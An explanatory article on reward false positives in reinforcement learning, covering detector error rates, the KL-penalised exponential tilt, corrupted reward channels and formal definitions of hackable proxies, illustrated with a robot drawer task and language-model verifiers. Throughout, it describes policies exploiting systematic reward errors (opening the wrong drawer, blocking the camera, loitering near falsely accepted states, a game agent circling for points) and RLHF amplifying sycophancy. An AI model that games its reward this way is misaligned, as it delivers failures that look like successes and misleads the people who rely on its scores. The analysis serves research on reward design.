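# Reward false positives and what they do to policy learning

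## What is a false positive in a reward, and how is it counted?

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times, a reward signal scores each attempt, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. A reward false positive is a failed attempt that the signal scores as a success. The algorithm receives only the score, so it reinforces the failure as it would a real success.

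The running example comes from *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which instructs a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer in a set. The arm succeeds if it opens that drawer by at least 54 millimetres. An upper drawer starts partly open, and sometimes the arm pulls that one instead. If it opens the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further and does not open the middle one far enough to succeed, the attempt is a wrong-object failure, meaning the arm performed the right action on an object the instruction did not name.

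The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, which training changes. Here it is a neural network that turns current observations into short bursts of arm movement. A *rollout*, or trajectory, is one complete attempt, with all its observations and actions in order. The *true reward* is the score the designer intends: 1 if the arm opened the middle drawer far enough, 0 if it did not. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, which *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) writes as V = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Much robot learning uses a single score for the whole rollout. If that score is 0 or 1 and there is no discounting, V is the policy's success rate.

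In simulation the true reward is easy to compute, because the physics engine stores the position of every joint and a short program can read off how far each drawer has moved. A real kitchen has no such readout. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 ways to judge robot behaviour, lists the true-or-false check on the final state as available only in simulation. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that outside simulators and specially instrumented rooms, the relevant quantities are usually noisy, incomplete or missing. A person could mark every attempt, but a single training run in the drawer study takes 5,040 rollouts. Engineers therefore train a model, called a *learned reward*, to score rollouts in place of the true reward, usually from camera images and the text of the instruction.

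### Kinds of learned reward

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts 114 reward methods for robots into five families. Three designs cover most of the cases relevant here.

The simplest learned reward is the success classifier, a network that takes an image and returns the probability that the task is done. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a typical way to train one. An operator steers the robot through the task and clicks a button when the robot has completed it. Images from those moments are labelled 1, all others are labelled 0, and a small network on top of a pretrained image model learns to tell them apart. The training set can be small. *HACTS* (2025) describes a classifier for closing a rubbish bin that learned from 200 positive examples and about 1,000 negative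 ones. *SERL* (2024) uses the logarithm of the classifier's probability as the reward. When the output is yes or no, the model is called a *success detector*. Part of the appeal is that nobody has to define success in coordinates. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) point out in *Replacing Rewards with Examples* that a user can specify the task of opening a door with pictures of open doors.

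Another design uses similarity as the reward. Models such as CLIP place images and sentences in one vector space, so the reward can be the closeness of a camera image to a sentence like "The cabinet drawer is fully open", or to a photograph of the finished state. This needs no labelled attempts, but the wording of the goal affects the score. *Reward-Zero* (2026) showed that phrasing the goal as an action ("Open the drawer by pulling the handle") led vision-language models to echo the goal in their descriptions of the scene, which raised the similarity score even when the robot had completed 0% of the task.

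Those vision-language models, which learn from large collections of images and text, can also judge a video directly. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) adapted one to answer yes or no to questions such as "Did the robot successfully insert a medium gear?" Newer models give grades. RoboReward grades a whole episode from 1 to 5, while *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) estimates at each frame how far the task has advanced and whether it is complete. In simulated tests, Lee and colleagues found that policies trained with learned progress grades did markedly better than those trained with learned yes-or-no verdicts, which helps explain why grading has spread.

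A grade becomes a pass-or-fail verdict only when someone sets a threshold, so a false-positive rate describes a model and a threshold together. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a vision-language model gave too many yes answers when prompted for a yes or no, and that accepting a rollout only when the model gave the word "yes" a probability above 0.8 removed many of the false positives. When training uses the raw grade without a threshold, the counterpart of a false positive is a failed rollout that scores about as high as the successful ones.

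### Four verdicts and the rates built from them

Suppose a weak drawer policy produces 1,000 rollouts, of which 20 succeed. A success detector accepts 90% of the successes and 5% of the failures.

| | Detector accepts | Detector rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer opened | 18 (true positives) | 2 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Drawer not opened | 49 (false positives) | 931 (true negatives) | 980 |

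The *false-positive rate* is the share of failed rollouts that the detector accepts, here 49 out of 980, or 5%. The *false-negative rate* is the share of successful rollouts it rejects, here 2 out of 20, or 10%. The *true-positive rate* is the share of successful rollouts it accepts, here 18 out of 20, or 90%. *Precision* is the share of accepted rollouts that succeeded, here 18 out of 67, or 27%. The other 49 are *accepted failures*, and they receive nearly three quarters of the reward.

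Nothing is wrong with the arithmetic, and by most standards nothing is very wrong with the detector. It is 18 times as likely to accept a success as a failure. Failures simply outnumber successes by 49 to 1. If p is the policy's success rate, T the true-positive rate and F the false-positive rate, then

precision = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

With the same detector and a policy that succeeds half the time, precision is 95%. In one of the drawer experiments by Luo and colleagues, the starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of rollouts, which would give a precision of 79%. At the original 2% success rate, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.2% to reach 90% precision. A reward is therefore least trustworthy at the start of training on a hard task, when the policy rarely succeeds and has the most to learn.

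Plain accuracy is misleading when most rollouts fail. The detector in the table gives the right verdict on 94.9% of rollouts, but a detector that rejects everything would score 98%. For this reason, Du and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures. It is 92.5% for the detector in the table and 50% for the one that rejects everything. *Youden's J* gives the same information on a different scale. It is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, so it is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a useless one and negative for a judge that accepts a larger share of failures than of successes. For the detector in the table, J = 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85.

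J has a direct meaning as a reward. A failure earns 0.05 on average and a success earns 0.90, and J is the gap between them. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, write this as

expected score = F + J × (true reward).

The same definitions apply to a *verifier*, the program or model that scores a language model's answer as right or wrong. In one reported comparison on a set of competition mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. A language model acting as judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50. Unlike precision, J does not change with the policy's success rate as long as the two error rates stay fixed. J is therefore better than precision for comparing verifiers, but it is a poor measure of how much of the reward in a particular batch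 goes to failures.

The usual summary for graded scores is *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC needs no threshold, but it averages over all failures, and some are harder to distinguish from successes than others. On the starting policy's drawer rollouts, Luo and colleagues measured an AUROC of .850 for Robometer. Against wrong-object failures alone it was .539, barely above chance. Wrong-object failures were only about 17% of all failures, so the easier cases dominated the overall average. If Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about .76.

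### Counting by frame and counting by rollout

The table above has one verdict per rollout, but many detectors give one per frame. In the bin-closing system, for example, the program queries the classifier at every step. Each frame of a failed rollout then gives the detector another chance to wrongly accept it.

If a detector wrongly accepts each frame of a failed rollout with 1% probability, independently of the other frames, the chance that it accepts none of 50 frames is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The chance that it accepts at least one is therefore 39%. If one accepted frame is enough to earn the reward, a 1% false-positive rate per frame becomes 39% per rollout. Among the 980 failures in the table, about 387 would be accepted instead of 49.

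The rule for combining frame verdicts is a design choice that changes the result a good deal. For tasks in a simulated household, Du and colleagues counted an episode as successful if the model accepted any clip in it, which lets errors accumulate in this way. For their robot tasks, they used only the first and last clips, and required the model to reject the first and accept the last. *EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the reward only after several consecutive frames exceed a high threshold. If three frames were required, the independent errors in the example would produce a false reward in about one in 21,000 failed rollouts.

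Errors in neighbouring video frames are unlikely to be independent, because the frames are nearly identical. A reflection that makes a closed drawer look open in one frame will usually do the same in the next. In the extreme case, the detector accepts every frame of 1% of the failed rollouts and no frame of the rest. The per-frame and per-rollout error rates are then both 1%, and requiring three accepted frames in a row removes none of the errors. A published per-frame error rate therefore cannot be converted into a per-rollout rate without knowing how the errors cluster.

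The two counts also have different denominators. While the drawer is still shut, a frame is either a true negative or a false positive, even if the rollout later counts as a success. In some systems, an acceptance also ends the episode. Zhang and colleagues' system stops when it gives the reward, and Robometer's own training recipe stops once the success probability passes 0.6. A wrong acceptance at frame 20 can therefore stop an arm that was about to open the drawer at frame 45, so the rollout fails but still gets the reward.

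### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

Two detectors with the same false-positive rate can make different kinds of mistakes. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish these kinds for language-model verifiers, and the distinction applies equally well to drawers.

A *random error* is one whose probability depends only on whether the rollout truly succeeded. For example, a software fault might overwrite 5% of the zeros in the reward log with ones, regardless of what the arm did. Every kind of failure is then equally likely to be recorded as a success, so the false-positive rate stays at 5% however the policy changes.

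A *systematic error* depends on some feature of the rollout, so a policy can learn to cause or avoid it. Suppose the detector counts a failure as a success whenever the gripper blocks the camera's view of the drawer front. If that happens in 5% of failed rollouts, the measured false-positive rate is 5%, the same as for the faulty log. If the policy later learns to hold the gripper there in 60% of its failures, the rate rises to 60%, even though the detector hasn't changed. The rate for systematic errors therefore depends on both the reward and the policy that produced the rollouts, and a test on rollouts from an earlier policy can go out of date.

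Some systematic errors never matter because the policy never produces the behavior that triggers them. A detector might accept a rollout in which the arm holds a photograph of an open drawer up to the camera, but no drawer policy is likely to do that. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive *exploitable* only if the policy can produce it often enough for training to reinforce it. Opening the upper drawer is a clear example. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of rollouts and committed wrong-object failures in another 14.1%, so a reward that accepts any open drawer would credit many of those failures from the first batch on.

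### Why learned rewards tend to accept too much

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) found in *Position* that three leading reward models for robots all over-reward behaviour that human judges would mark down, including shortcuts that only appear to complete a task. They blame a shortage of failed attempts in the training data. Collecting failures takes time and sometimes damages hardware, and the people who assemble robot datasets often filter them out or withhold them. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) gives the same explanation, and Lee and colleagues describe the large public collections as consisting mostly of successful demonstrations.

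A reward model trained on few failures has little information about where success ends. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) described a severe form of this problem, in which a policy reaches states unlike any in the classifier's training set and they are labeled as successes. Only negative examples covering the whole state space would rule this out. Progress labels can add another bias. Robometer's training targets for expert demonstrations rise in proportion to elapsed time, which is reasonable when every demonstration ends in success, but it also means that an arm moving smoothly for the usual length of time resembles one that is making progress.

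Limited camera views can also cause false positives. Liang, Lin and colleagues labelled 1,117 videos of real robots and found that over a third of the single camera views gave only partial or insufficient evidence of whether the robot had done the task. None of the 27 reward models and general-purpose models they tested could report that evidence was missing. If a gripper blocks the view of a drawer, for example, such a model still has to predict whether the task was done, and a model trained mostly on successes may be biased toward predicting success.

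The weakest point may be the link between the instruction and the object. An arm that opens the wrong drawer still reaches, grasps and pulls until a drawer is open, so the rollout differs from a success only by one word in the instruction. Luo and colleagues tested whether Robometer's score depended on that word by changing the instruction to name the upper drawer. Robometer still scored rollouts that opened the middle drawer above those that opened the upper one.

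## Why does training pull a policy towards failures that are rewarded?

Robometer has trouble telling one drawer from another, but this does harm only when a learning algorithm uses Robometer's scores to change the policy.

### From one accepted failure to many

Suppose a faulty reward gives 1 whenever any drawer opens and 0 otherwise. Luo and colleagues ran 126 rollouts in each round of training, so a first batch from their starting policy would contain about 22 successes, 18 wrong-object failures and 86 rollouts with a reward of 0. The average reward would be about 0.31.

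Policy-gradient algorithms subtract this average from each rollout's reward to get the rollout's *advantage*, which here is 0.69 for rollouts that opened any drawer and −0.31 for the rest. They then adjust the network to make the actions in rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and the actions in the others less probable. They credit the reach towards the upper drawer as much as the reach towards the middle one, because the calculation doesn't use the true reward.

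Suppose one update makes each accepted rollout 1.65 times as likely relative to each rejected one. Wrong-object failures then rise from 14% of rollouts to 19%, and the next batch contains about 24 of them instead of 18. A second update of the same size takes them to 25%. Successes rise from 17% to 30% over the same two updates, so anyone who watched only the success rate would think training was going well. As the average reward rises, the advantages shrink. When nearly every rollout earns a reward of 1, the policy stops changing but still produces wrong-object failures.

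Language-model training often uses *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which samples several answers to one question and compares them with each other. Gupta and Joshi give its advantage as

A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation),

with a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. In a group of eight with one correct answer, one accepted wrong answer and six rejected ones, both accepted answers get an advantage of 1.73. On a harder question the model might produce no correct answer at all, while the verifier accepts one of the eight wrong ones. That answer gets an advantage of 2.65. With an accurate verifier the group would have taught the model nothing, since eight equal rewards leave no differences to learn from. The false positive turns it into a group that teaches only the mistake, and pushes harder than the correct answer did in the easier group.

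### The exponential tilt

Single updates don't show where the process ends. There is an exact answer when the objective includes a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving away from the initial policy. Write π₀(τ) for the initial probability of a rollout τ and π(τ) for its probability after training. The objective is to maximise

Σ π(τ) r(τ) − β KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(τ) log[π(τ)/π₀(τ)].

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. The coefficient β sets how heavily training penalises this divergence, so 1/β measures how strongly training optimises the reward.

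*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the short derivation. The probabilities must sum to 1, so add a multiplier λ for that constraint, differentiate with respect to π(τ) and set the result to zero:

r(τ) − β(log[π(τ)/π₀(τ)] + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for log π(τ) gives log π₀(τ) + r(τ)/β plus a constant. Exponentiating gives

π*(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / Z,

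where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the *exponential tilt*: training multiplies each rollout's initial probability by the exponential of its scaled reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that no other distribution does as well. The objective equals β log Z − β KL(π‖π*), and since a divergence is never negative, the maximum is at π = π*.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, with the initial policy as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence, and the trained policy as the posterior. Under this interpretation, a false positive is false evidence, and the update gives it as much weight as true evidence.

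The tilt multiplies each rollout's probability under the starting policy, so a failure that the starting policy never produces stays at zero probability whatever its score. Suppose one rollout in a million is a failure scoring 1, while one in ten is a success scoring 0.9. The failure becomes as likely as the success only when 1/β reaches about 115. The idea of an exploitable false positive is based on this arithmetic.

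For a robot, the formula is an idealisation. It reweights whole rollouts, including the parts that depend on physics and luck, but the policy controls only its actions. The network also learns movements it hardly ever made before, which no reweighting of old rollouts can describe. Luo and colleagues therefore treat the tilt as a first-order description when they fine-tune the full network.

### Which outcomes grow

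Now group the rollouts into outcomes, such as success, accepted failure and rejected failure. The tilt multiplies an outcome's share by the average of exp(r/β) within that outcome, divided by the same average over all rollouts. When optimisation is weak, exp(r/β) is approximately 1 + r/β, and the rate of change simplifies to

d log(share of outcome) / d(1/β) = mean reward of the outcome − mean reward of all rollouts.

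An accepted failure therefore becomes more common if it scores above the average, even when success scores higher. On a hard task the average is low because most rollouts fail in ways that score almost nothing. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived the same condition in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* for language models that endorse a user's mistaken belief. Under weak optimisation, such agreement becomes more common if it scores higher on average than correction does.

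Suppose 10% of a policy's rollouts are successes that score 0.9, 10% are accepted failures that score 0.8, and 80% are rejected failures that score 0.1. The mean score is 0.25, so successes start 0.65 above the mean and accepted failures start 0.55 above it. The table gives the shares of successes and accepted failures after the tilt, both for this reward and for one that scores accepted failures 0.95. Rejected failures make up the rest.

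| 1/β | Successes (failures score 0.8) | Accepted failures (score 0.8) | Successes (failures score 0.95) | Accepted failures (score 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 29% | 24% | 27% | 30% |
| 5 | 57% | 35% | 41% | 53% |
| 10 | 73% | 27% | 38% | 62% |
| 20 | 88% | 12% | 27% | 73% |

When accepted failures score 0.8, their share more than triples before it falls. While rejected failures are common, successes and accepted failures both replace them. By 1/β = 5, rejected failures are down to 8% and the mean reward has reached 0.80, so accepted failures no longer score above the average. After that, their share shrinks as successes, which score slightly more, replace them. A training run that stopped near the middle of the table would leave a policy with over three times as many accepted failures as it started with, even though the reward ranks the outcomes in the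 right order.

At a score of 0.95, the early rows look much the same. The success rate quadruples to a peak of about 41% and then starts to fall, while the measured reward keeps rising. Luo and colleagues describe the rise and fall as two regimes of one process. In the first, successes and rewarded failures both replace low-scoring failures. In the second, the highest-scoring failures replace successes.

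The average in the growth condition has to cover the rollouts that accepted failures compete with. In the table, an accepted failure can replace any other rollout. Suppose instead that the arm fumbles 80% of the time whatever the training does, and training can change only which drawer it heads for. Accepted failures then compete only with successes. Their score of 0.8 is below the average for those two groups, 0.85, so their share shrinks from the start. At 1/β = 10 they make up 5% of rollouts, against 27% in the table, with the same reward and initial shares. Luo and colleagues found both kinds of competition in their robot tasks, and the direction of their predictions depended on which rollouts competed.

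Mean reward can also mislead when scores vary within an outcome. Suppose 10% of rollouts are failures in which the gripper blocks the camera. Of these, 19 in 20 score 0.1, and the remaining one scores 1 because of a particular arm position, so their mean is 0.145. If another 10% of rollouts are successes scoring 0.9 and all the others score 0.1, the overall mean is about 0.18. Blocked-camera failures are below that mean, so by the growth condition they should decline at first, and they do fall to 8% at 1/β = 5. But as 1/β rises, the exponential gives more and more weight to the top scores. By 1/β = 20 these failures are back up to 27% of rollouts, nearly all of them with that arm position, and at 30 they make up half. Shapira and colleagues make the general point that the sign of the effect can flip as optimisation strengthens, for the same reason.

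This reversal happens only if the false positives follow a pattern that the policy can learn. If the score of 1 were instead assigned at random after each rollout, these failures would all have an expected reward of 0.145, whatever the arm position, and would keep declining. The policy learns from expected reward, and random false positives raise it equally for every failure, so no failure gains an advantage over the others.

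### When success and failure score exactly the same

A yes-or-no detector gives every accepted rollout a score of 1, whether or not the drawer opened. The tilt therefore multiplies successes and accepted failures by the same factor, and their ratio stays the same. If the two start out equally common, each approaches 50% of rollouts. If accepted failures start out three times as common as successes, accepted failures approach 75%. In Dymetman's terms, the limit is the *filtered model*, which is the initial policy with every rejected output removed and the relative proportions of the rest unchanged.

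Without the KL penalty, there is no single best policy. Every policy that produces only accepted rollouts earns the maximum reward of 1, including one that always opens the upper drawer. Dymetman notes that the basic policy-gradient objective is flat across all of these policies. The policy that training reaches therefore depends on where training starts and the path it takes.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out that path for a stripped-down learner that has one adjustable number per outcome. For outcomes i and j with probabilities p and advantages a,

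d log(pᵢ/pⱼ) / dt = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

If the advantages are equal, the more common outcome gets the larger update because the learner samples it more often, so its lead grows. Suppose such a learner starts with 10% successes, 15% accepted failures and 75% rejected failures, scored 1, 1 and 0. The tilt would preserve the 1.5 ratio of accepted failures to successes and end at 60% accepted failures. Under the equation above, accepted failures reach 78% by the time rejected failures have dropped to about 4%, and 88% by the time rejected failures have dropped below 1%.

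Sinha and colleagues call this kind of collapse inevitable, but their result is for expected reward without a KL penalty. Adding the penalty pulls the ratio back towards its initial value, though how well this works depends on what the network can represent. Dymetman gives an example with five outputs and two imperfect candidates. One candidate nearly matches the filtered model but produces accepted outputs 93% of the time. The other produces them 98% of the time, but in badly distorted proportions. When the penalty's weight, β, is small enough, the distorted candidate has the higher objective.

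The same trade-off arises between drawers. Suppose the network could learn to open the middle drawer in 93% of attempts or the upper one in 98%. If the detector accepts both, opening the upper drawer, which is the wrong one, would earn an average of 0.05 more reward per attempt. In the running example, the upper drawer may well be easier to pull because it starts partly open.

### A false goal that is closer than the true one

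Other algorithms learn values. For each situation and action they estimate the discounted reward still to come, and they act on the highest estimate. The standard update sets the estimate for a step to

reward now + γ × (best estimate at the next state),

where γ is the discount factor. When a detector wrongly accepts a state, the reward of 1 enters the estimate for the step that led there. The next updates carry 0.95 of it one step further back, then 0.90, and so on along every path the agent has tried. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) trained one such algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), on deliberately corrupted rewards. Its definition of a false positive is a positive reward for reaching an observation whose real state is not the goal.

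With γ = 0.95, a true goal 20 steps away has a discounted value of 0.95²⁰, or 0.36, while a falsely accepted state 5 steps away has a value of 0.95⁵, or 0.77. An agent that goes to the false goal has learned the optimal policy for the reward it receives, so more exploration or a better optimiser would not help. Any score above 0.46 at the false goal is enough to give it a higher discounted value than the true goal. A fixed penalty per step, which Robometer's published training recipe includes, also favours whichever accepted state the agent can reach sooner.

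The false verdict can also be unreliable. Suppose the detector accepts the nearby state with probability 0.1 at each step, drawing afresh every time, and acceptance ends the episode. The value V of waiting there satisfies

V = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95 × V,

so V = 0.69. Discounting by the 5 steps needed to get there gives 0.53, still well above 0.36. Waiting pays as long as the false-positive rate per step exceeds about 4%. A detector can thus be right 95% of the time about a state and still make loitering in it the best available plan.

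Waiting near the goal is the agent's better choice only because the detector draws a new verdict at each check. If the detector reached one verdict on arrival and kept it, the nearby state would be worth only 0.1 × 0.77, or 0.08, and the agent would do better to go for the true goal. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) raises the same issue for a system that uses a success detector to decide when to move from one command to the next. Its experiments injected errors independently at each check, so a wrongly rejected success was usually accepted a moment later. The paper warns that the clustered errors of a real detector could persist for a long time. Persistent errors would make missed successes worse in that system, but in the waiting example they would remove the advantage of staying near the goal, at least until the agent learns which views the detector always accepts.

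The result also depends on the error occurring in only one state. If every unfinished state had the same 10% chance of acceptance, the agent could also be accepted on its way to the goal. Walking to the true goal would then be worth 0.67 and standing still 0.66, which leaves almost none of the earlier incentive to reach the goal.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) illustrates a misspecified reward with a familiar case of a false goal, from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly, but the agent also earned reward for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same few targets repeatedly. As DeepMind (2020) points out, the extra reward had made going in circles the optimal policy.

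### Corrupted rewards in the worst case

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies how bad this can get. In its model, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. In one example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. The corruption is a fixed function of the state and its true reward, so the agent cannot average it away by revisiting the state. The paper measures the damage as *regret*, the true reward an agent loses compared with a policy chosen with knowledge of which environment the agent is in.

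If rewards can be corrupted in any way, no agent can do well in every environment. Each environment has a counterpart in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both, and whatever true reward it gains in one it loses in the other. Everitt and colleagues use this to prove that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

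That theorem allows the observed reward to be unrelated to the true one, which is too pessimistic for any real detector. Their second result is more informative because it holds even when the problem is easy. The agent can reach every state and stay in any of them, high-reward states are common, and as few as two states are corrupt. Long-run regret can still be 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states the designers have not guaranteed to be uncorrupted.

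Suppose there are 100 states with observed rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The observed reward matches the true reward in every state except two: the state with an observed reward of 1 has a true reward of 0.01, and the state with an observed reward of 0.01 has a true reward of 1. An agent that maximises observed reward explores until it finds the overrated state, then stays there. It receives a true reward of 0.01 per step when 1 was available, so its regret is 0.99 per step. The false positive causes nearly all of this regret, because even without the underrated state, the best remaining state would give 0.99.

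An agent that accounts for the corruption can do just as badly. Everitt and colleagues also analysed a Bayesian agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about true ones. Without another source of information, it cannot tell which states are corrupt. It still ends up preferring one state, and in some environment consistent with all its observations, that state's observed reward is false. Revisiting the state doesn't help, because it returns the same false reward each time.

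These statements concern the worst environment in a class and an agent that has had time to explore all of it. Tabular Q-learning, a simple algorithm that stores one value for each state and action, approaches that ideal in small problems and converges to the policy that maximises observed reward. A robot policy that starts from demonstrations and trains for a few thousand rollouts is far from visiting every state, and a corrupted state it never reaches does it no harm.

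### When a proxy counts as hackable

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent finds an optimum. It calls the reward used in training the *proxy*. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if they rank some two policies in opposite orders, so that improving on the proxy can mean doing worse on the true reward. This is possible when the task is to open the middle drawer but the proxy accepts any open drawer. A policy that opens the middle drawer in 60% of attempts scores 0.6 on both rewards, while one that opens only the upper drawer, in 80% of attempts, scores 0.8 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward.

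Not every incomplete reward is hackable. In one of their examples, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen can create ties, but it never reverses the owner's ranking of two outcomes. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning both of the other rooms, which the owner would prefer, so the proxy is hackable with respect to the owner's reward.

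Such omissions are harmless only when the set of available policies is limited. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set includes every small variation around some policy, a proxy that is not constant can be unhackable only if it ranks all the available policies exactly as the true reward does, ties included. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward function has one direction of steepest improvement in the space of those frequencies. Unless the two rewards have the same direction, the policy can move in some direction that raises one and lowers the other, because every small variation is available. Allowing only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't avoid this problem, because those sets contain small variations too.

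Random errors pass this test. With one verdict per rollout, the expected score is F + J × (true reward), where F is the false-positive rate and J is Youden's J. This score ranks all policies correctly whenever J is positive, however high F is. Almost any systematic error fails the test, even if it is rare, but the theorem doesn't show how much a given systematic error matters.

Skalse and colleagues show that if the set of policies is finite, any true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by also requiring that the policies' action frequencies not all lie on a single line. Neural networks may fit neither result, since they represent infinitely many policies but not necessarily every small variation of any one of them. The theorems also assume finitely many states and actions and a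 reward that depends only on the current state and action.

The definition is also strict because it ignores the path training takes. A pair counts as hackable even if no algorithm would ever reach the two offending policies. The paper that proposes the definition acknowledges that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more lenient alternative, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses. The proxy must first correlate with the true reward on the initial policy's behaviour, and it counts as hackable only if the policy that is optimal for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the initial policy did.

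The two definitions give different results on the three-outcome example. Both versions of the reward are hackable by the standard of Skalse and colleagues. Even when accepted failures score 0.8, a policy that produces only accepted failures outscores one that succeeds half the time and otherwise earns 0.1. That version is not hackable by the more lenient standard, because its optimal policy always succeeds. The version that scores accepted failures 0.95 is hackable by both standards, because its optimal policy never succeeds, even though its correlation with the true reward on the initial rollouts is 0.64. Under the tilt, though, the success rate for this version drops below its initial 10% only when 1/β passes about 44, so a policy trained less hard than that would still succeed more often than it did at the start.

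## Do false positives that fall at random change where learning ends?

Random errors don't change which policy is best, as long as J is positive and every episode has the same length. They can still lower the success rate that a real training run reaches, and experiments on language models have given conflicting estimates of how much.

### Why the best policy stays the same

When each rollout gets one verdict, a policy with success rate p receives an average reward of F + Jp, where F is the false-positive rate and J is the true-positive rate minus F. A positive J therefore keeps policies in the right order. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) derive the same expression for language models in *Noise-corrected GRPO* and let the error rates differ between questions. A poor detector that accepts 60% of failures and 70% of successes has a J of 0.1. With that detector, a drawer policy that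 succeeds 80% of the time still averages a higher reward than one that succeeds 60% of the time, 0.68 compared with 0.66.

But it wins by much less. Under the true reward the gap is 0.20, and about 40 rollouts from each policy make it twice its standard error. With this detector it takes about 4,400 from each, close to the 5,040 rollouts in a training run of the drawer study. The number of rollouts needed to tell two policies apart grows roughly as 1/J².

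The argument also assumes that every policy receives the same number of verdicts. If the detector scores each step, the expected total is

J × (true total) + F × (1 + γ + γ² + …),

with one term in the bracket for each step of the episode. When every episode lasts 50 steps, the second part is a constant. When the policy controls the length, the second part rewards it for staying longer. Suppose F is 0.05, the true-positive rate T is 0.90, there is no discounting, and the episode ends once the drawer is really open. Opening the drawer on step 20 earns 19 × 0.05 + 0.90 = 1.85. Leaving it shut for 50 steps earns 2.50.

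A different problem arises when the first accepted frame earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, as in several robot systems. A motionless arm then gets 50 chances at a false positive. With the same detector, whose errors are independent and whose J is 0.85 per frame, it collects the reward in 92% of episodes. It therefore scores higher than an arm that opens the drawer on step 20 in 70% of attempts and trips a safety stop at that point in the rest, which collects the reward in about 89% of episodes.

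Language-model verifiers usually give one verdict per finished answer, which avoids both problems. Most research on random errors uses them.

### How the share of wrong answers changes during training

Even if the best policy is unchanged, training may not reach it. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out the path training takes under GRPO, the algorithm that compares several answers to the same question. They treat each complete answer as a single choice. Let b be the share of answers to one question that are wrong.

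In a large group, the mean reward that GRPO subtracts is q = T − Jb, and the standard deviation it divides by is σ = √(q(1 − q)). Right answers earn T on average and wrong ones earn F, so their average advantages differ by

(T − F)/σ = J/σ.

Suppose the model gets a question right 20% of the time, and the verifier accepts 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones. The mean reward is 0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.48. Right answers get an average advantage of 0.84 and wrong ones −0.21, a gap of 1.05. With a perfect verifier, the averages would be 2.0 and −0.5, a gap of 2.5.

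The next step turns this gap into a change in the policy. In the simplest version, the model has one adjustable number z, and b = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Raising z slightly makes wrong answers more likely and right ones less likely. Averaged over both kinds of answer, the policy-gradient update changes z in proportion to −b(1 − b)J/σ. A change in z in turn changes b by b(1 − b) times as much. Multiplying the two gives

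db/dt = −η (J/σ) b²(1 − b)²,

where η is the learning rate.

Every factor apart from J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- If J is above 0, the share of wrong answers falls towards 0.
- If J is 0, the average update is zero and the share has no tendency to move either way.
- If J is below 0, the share of wrong answers rises towards 1.

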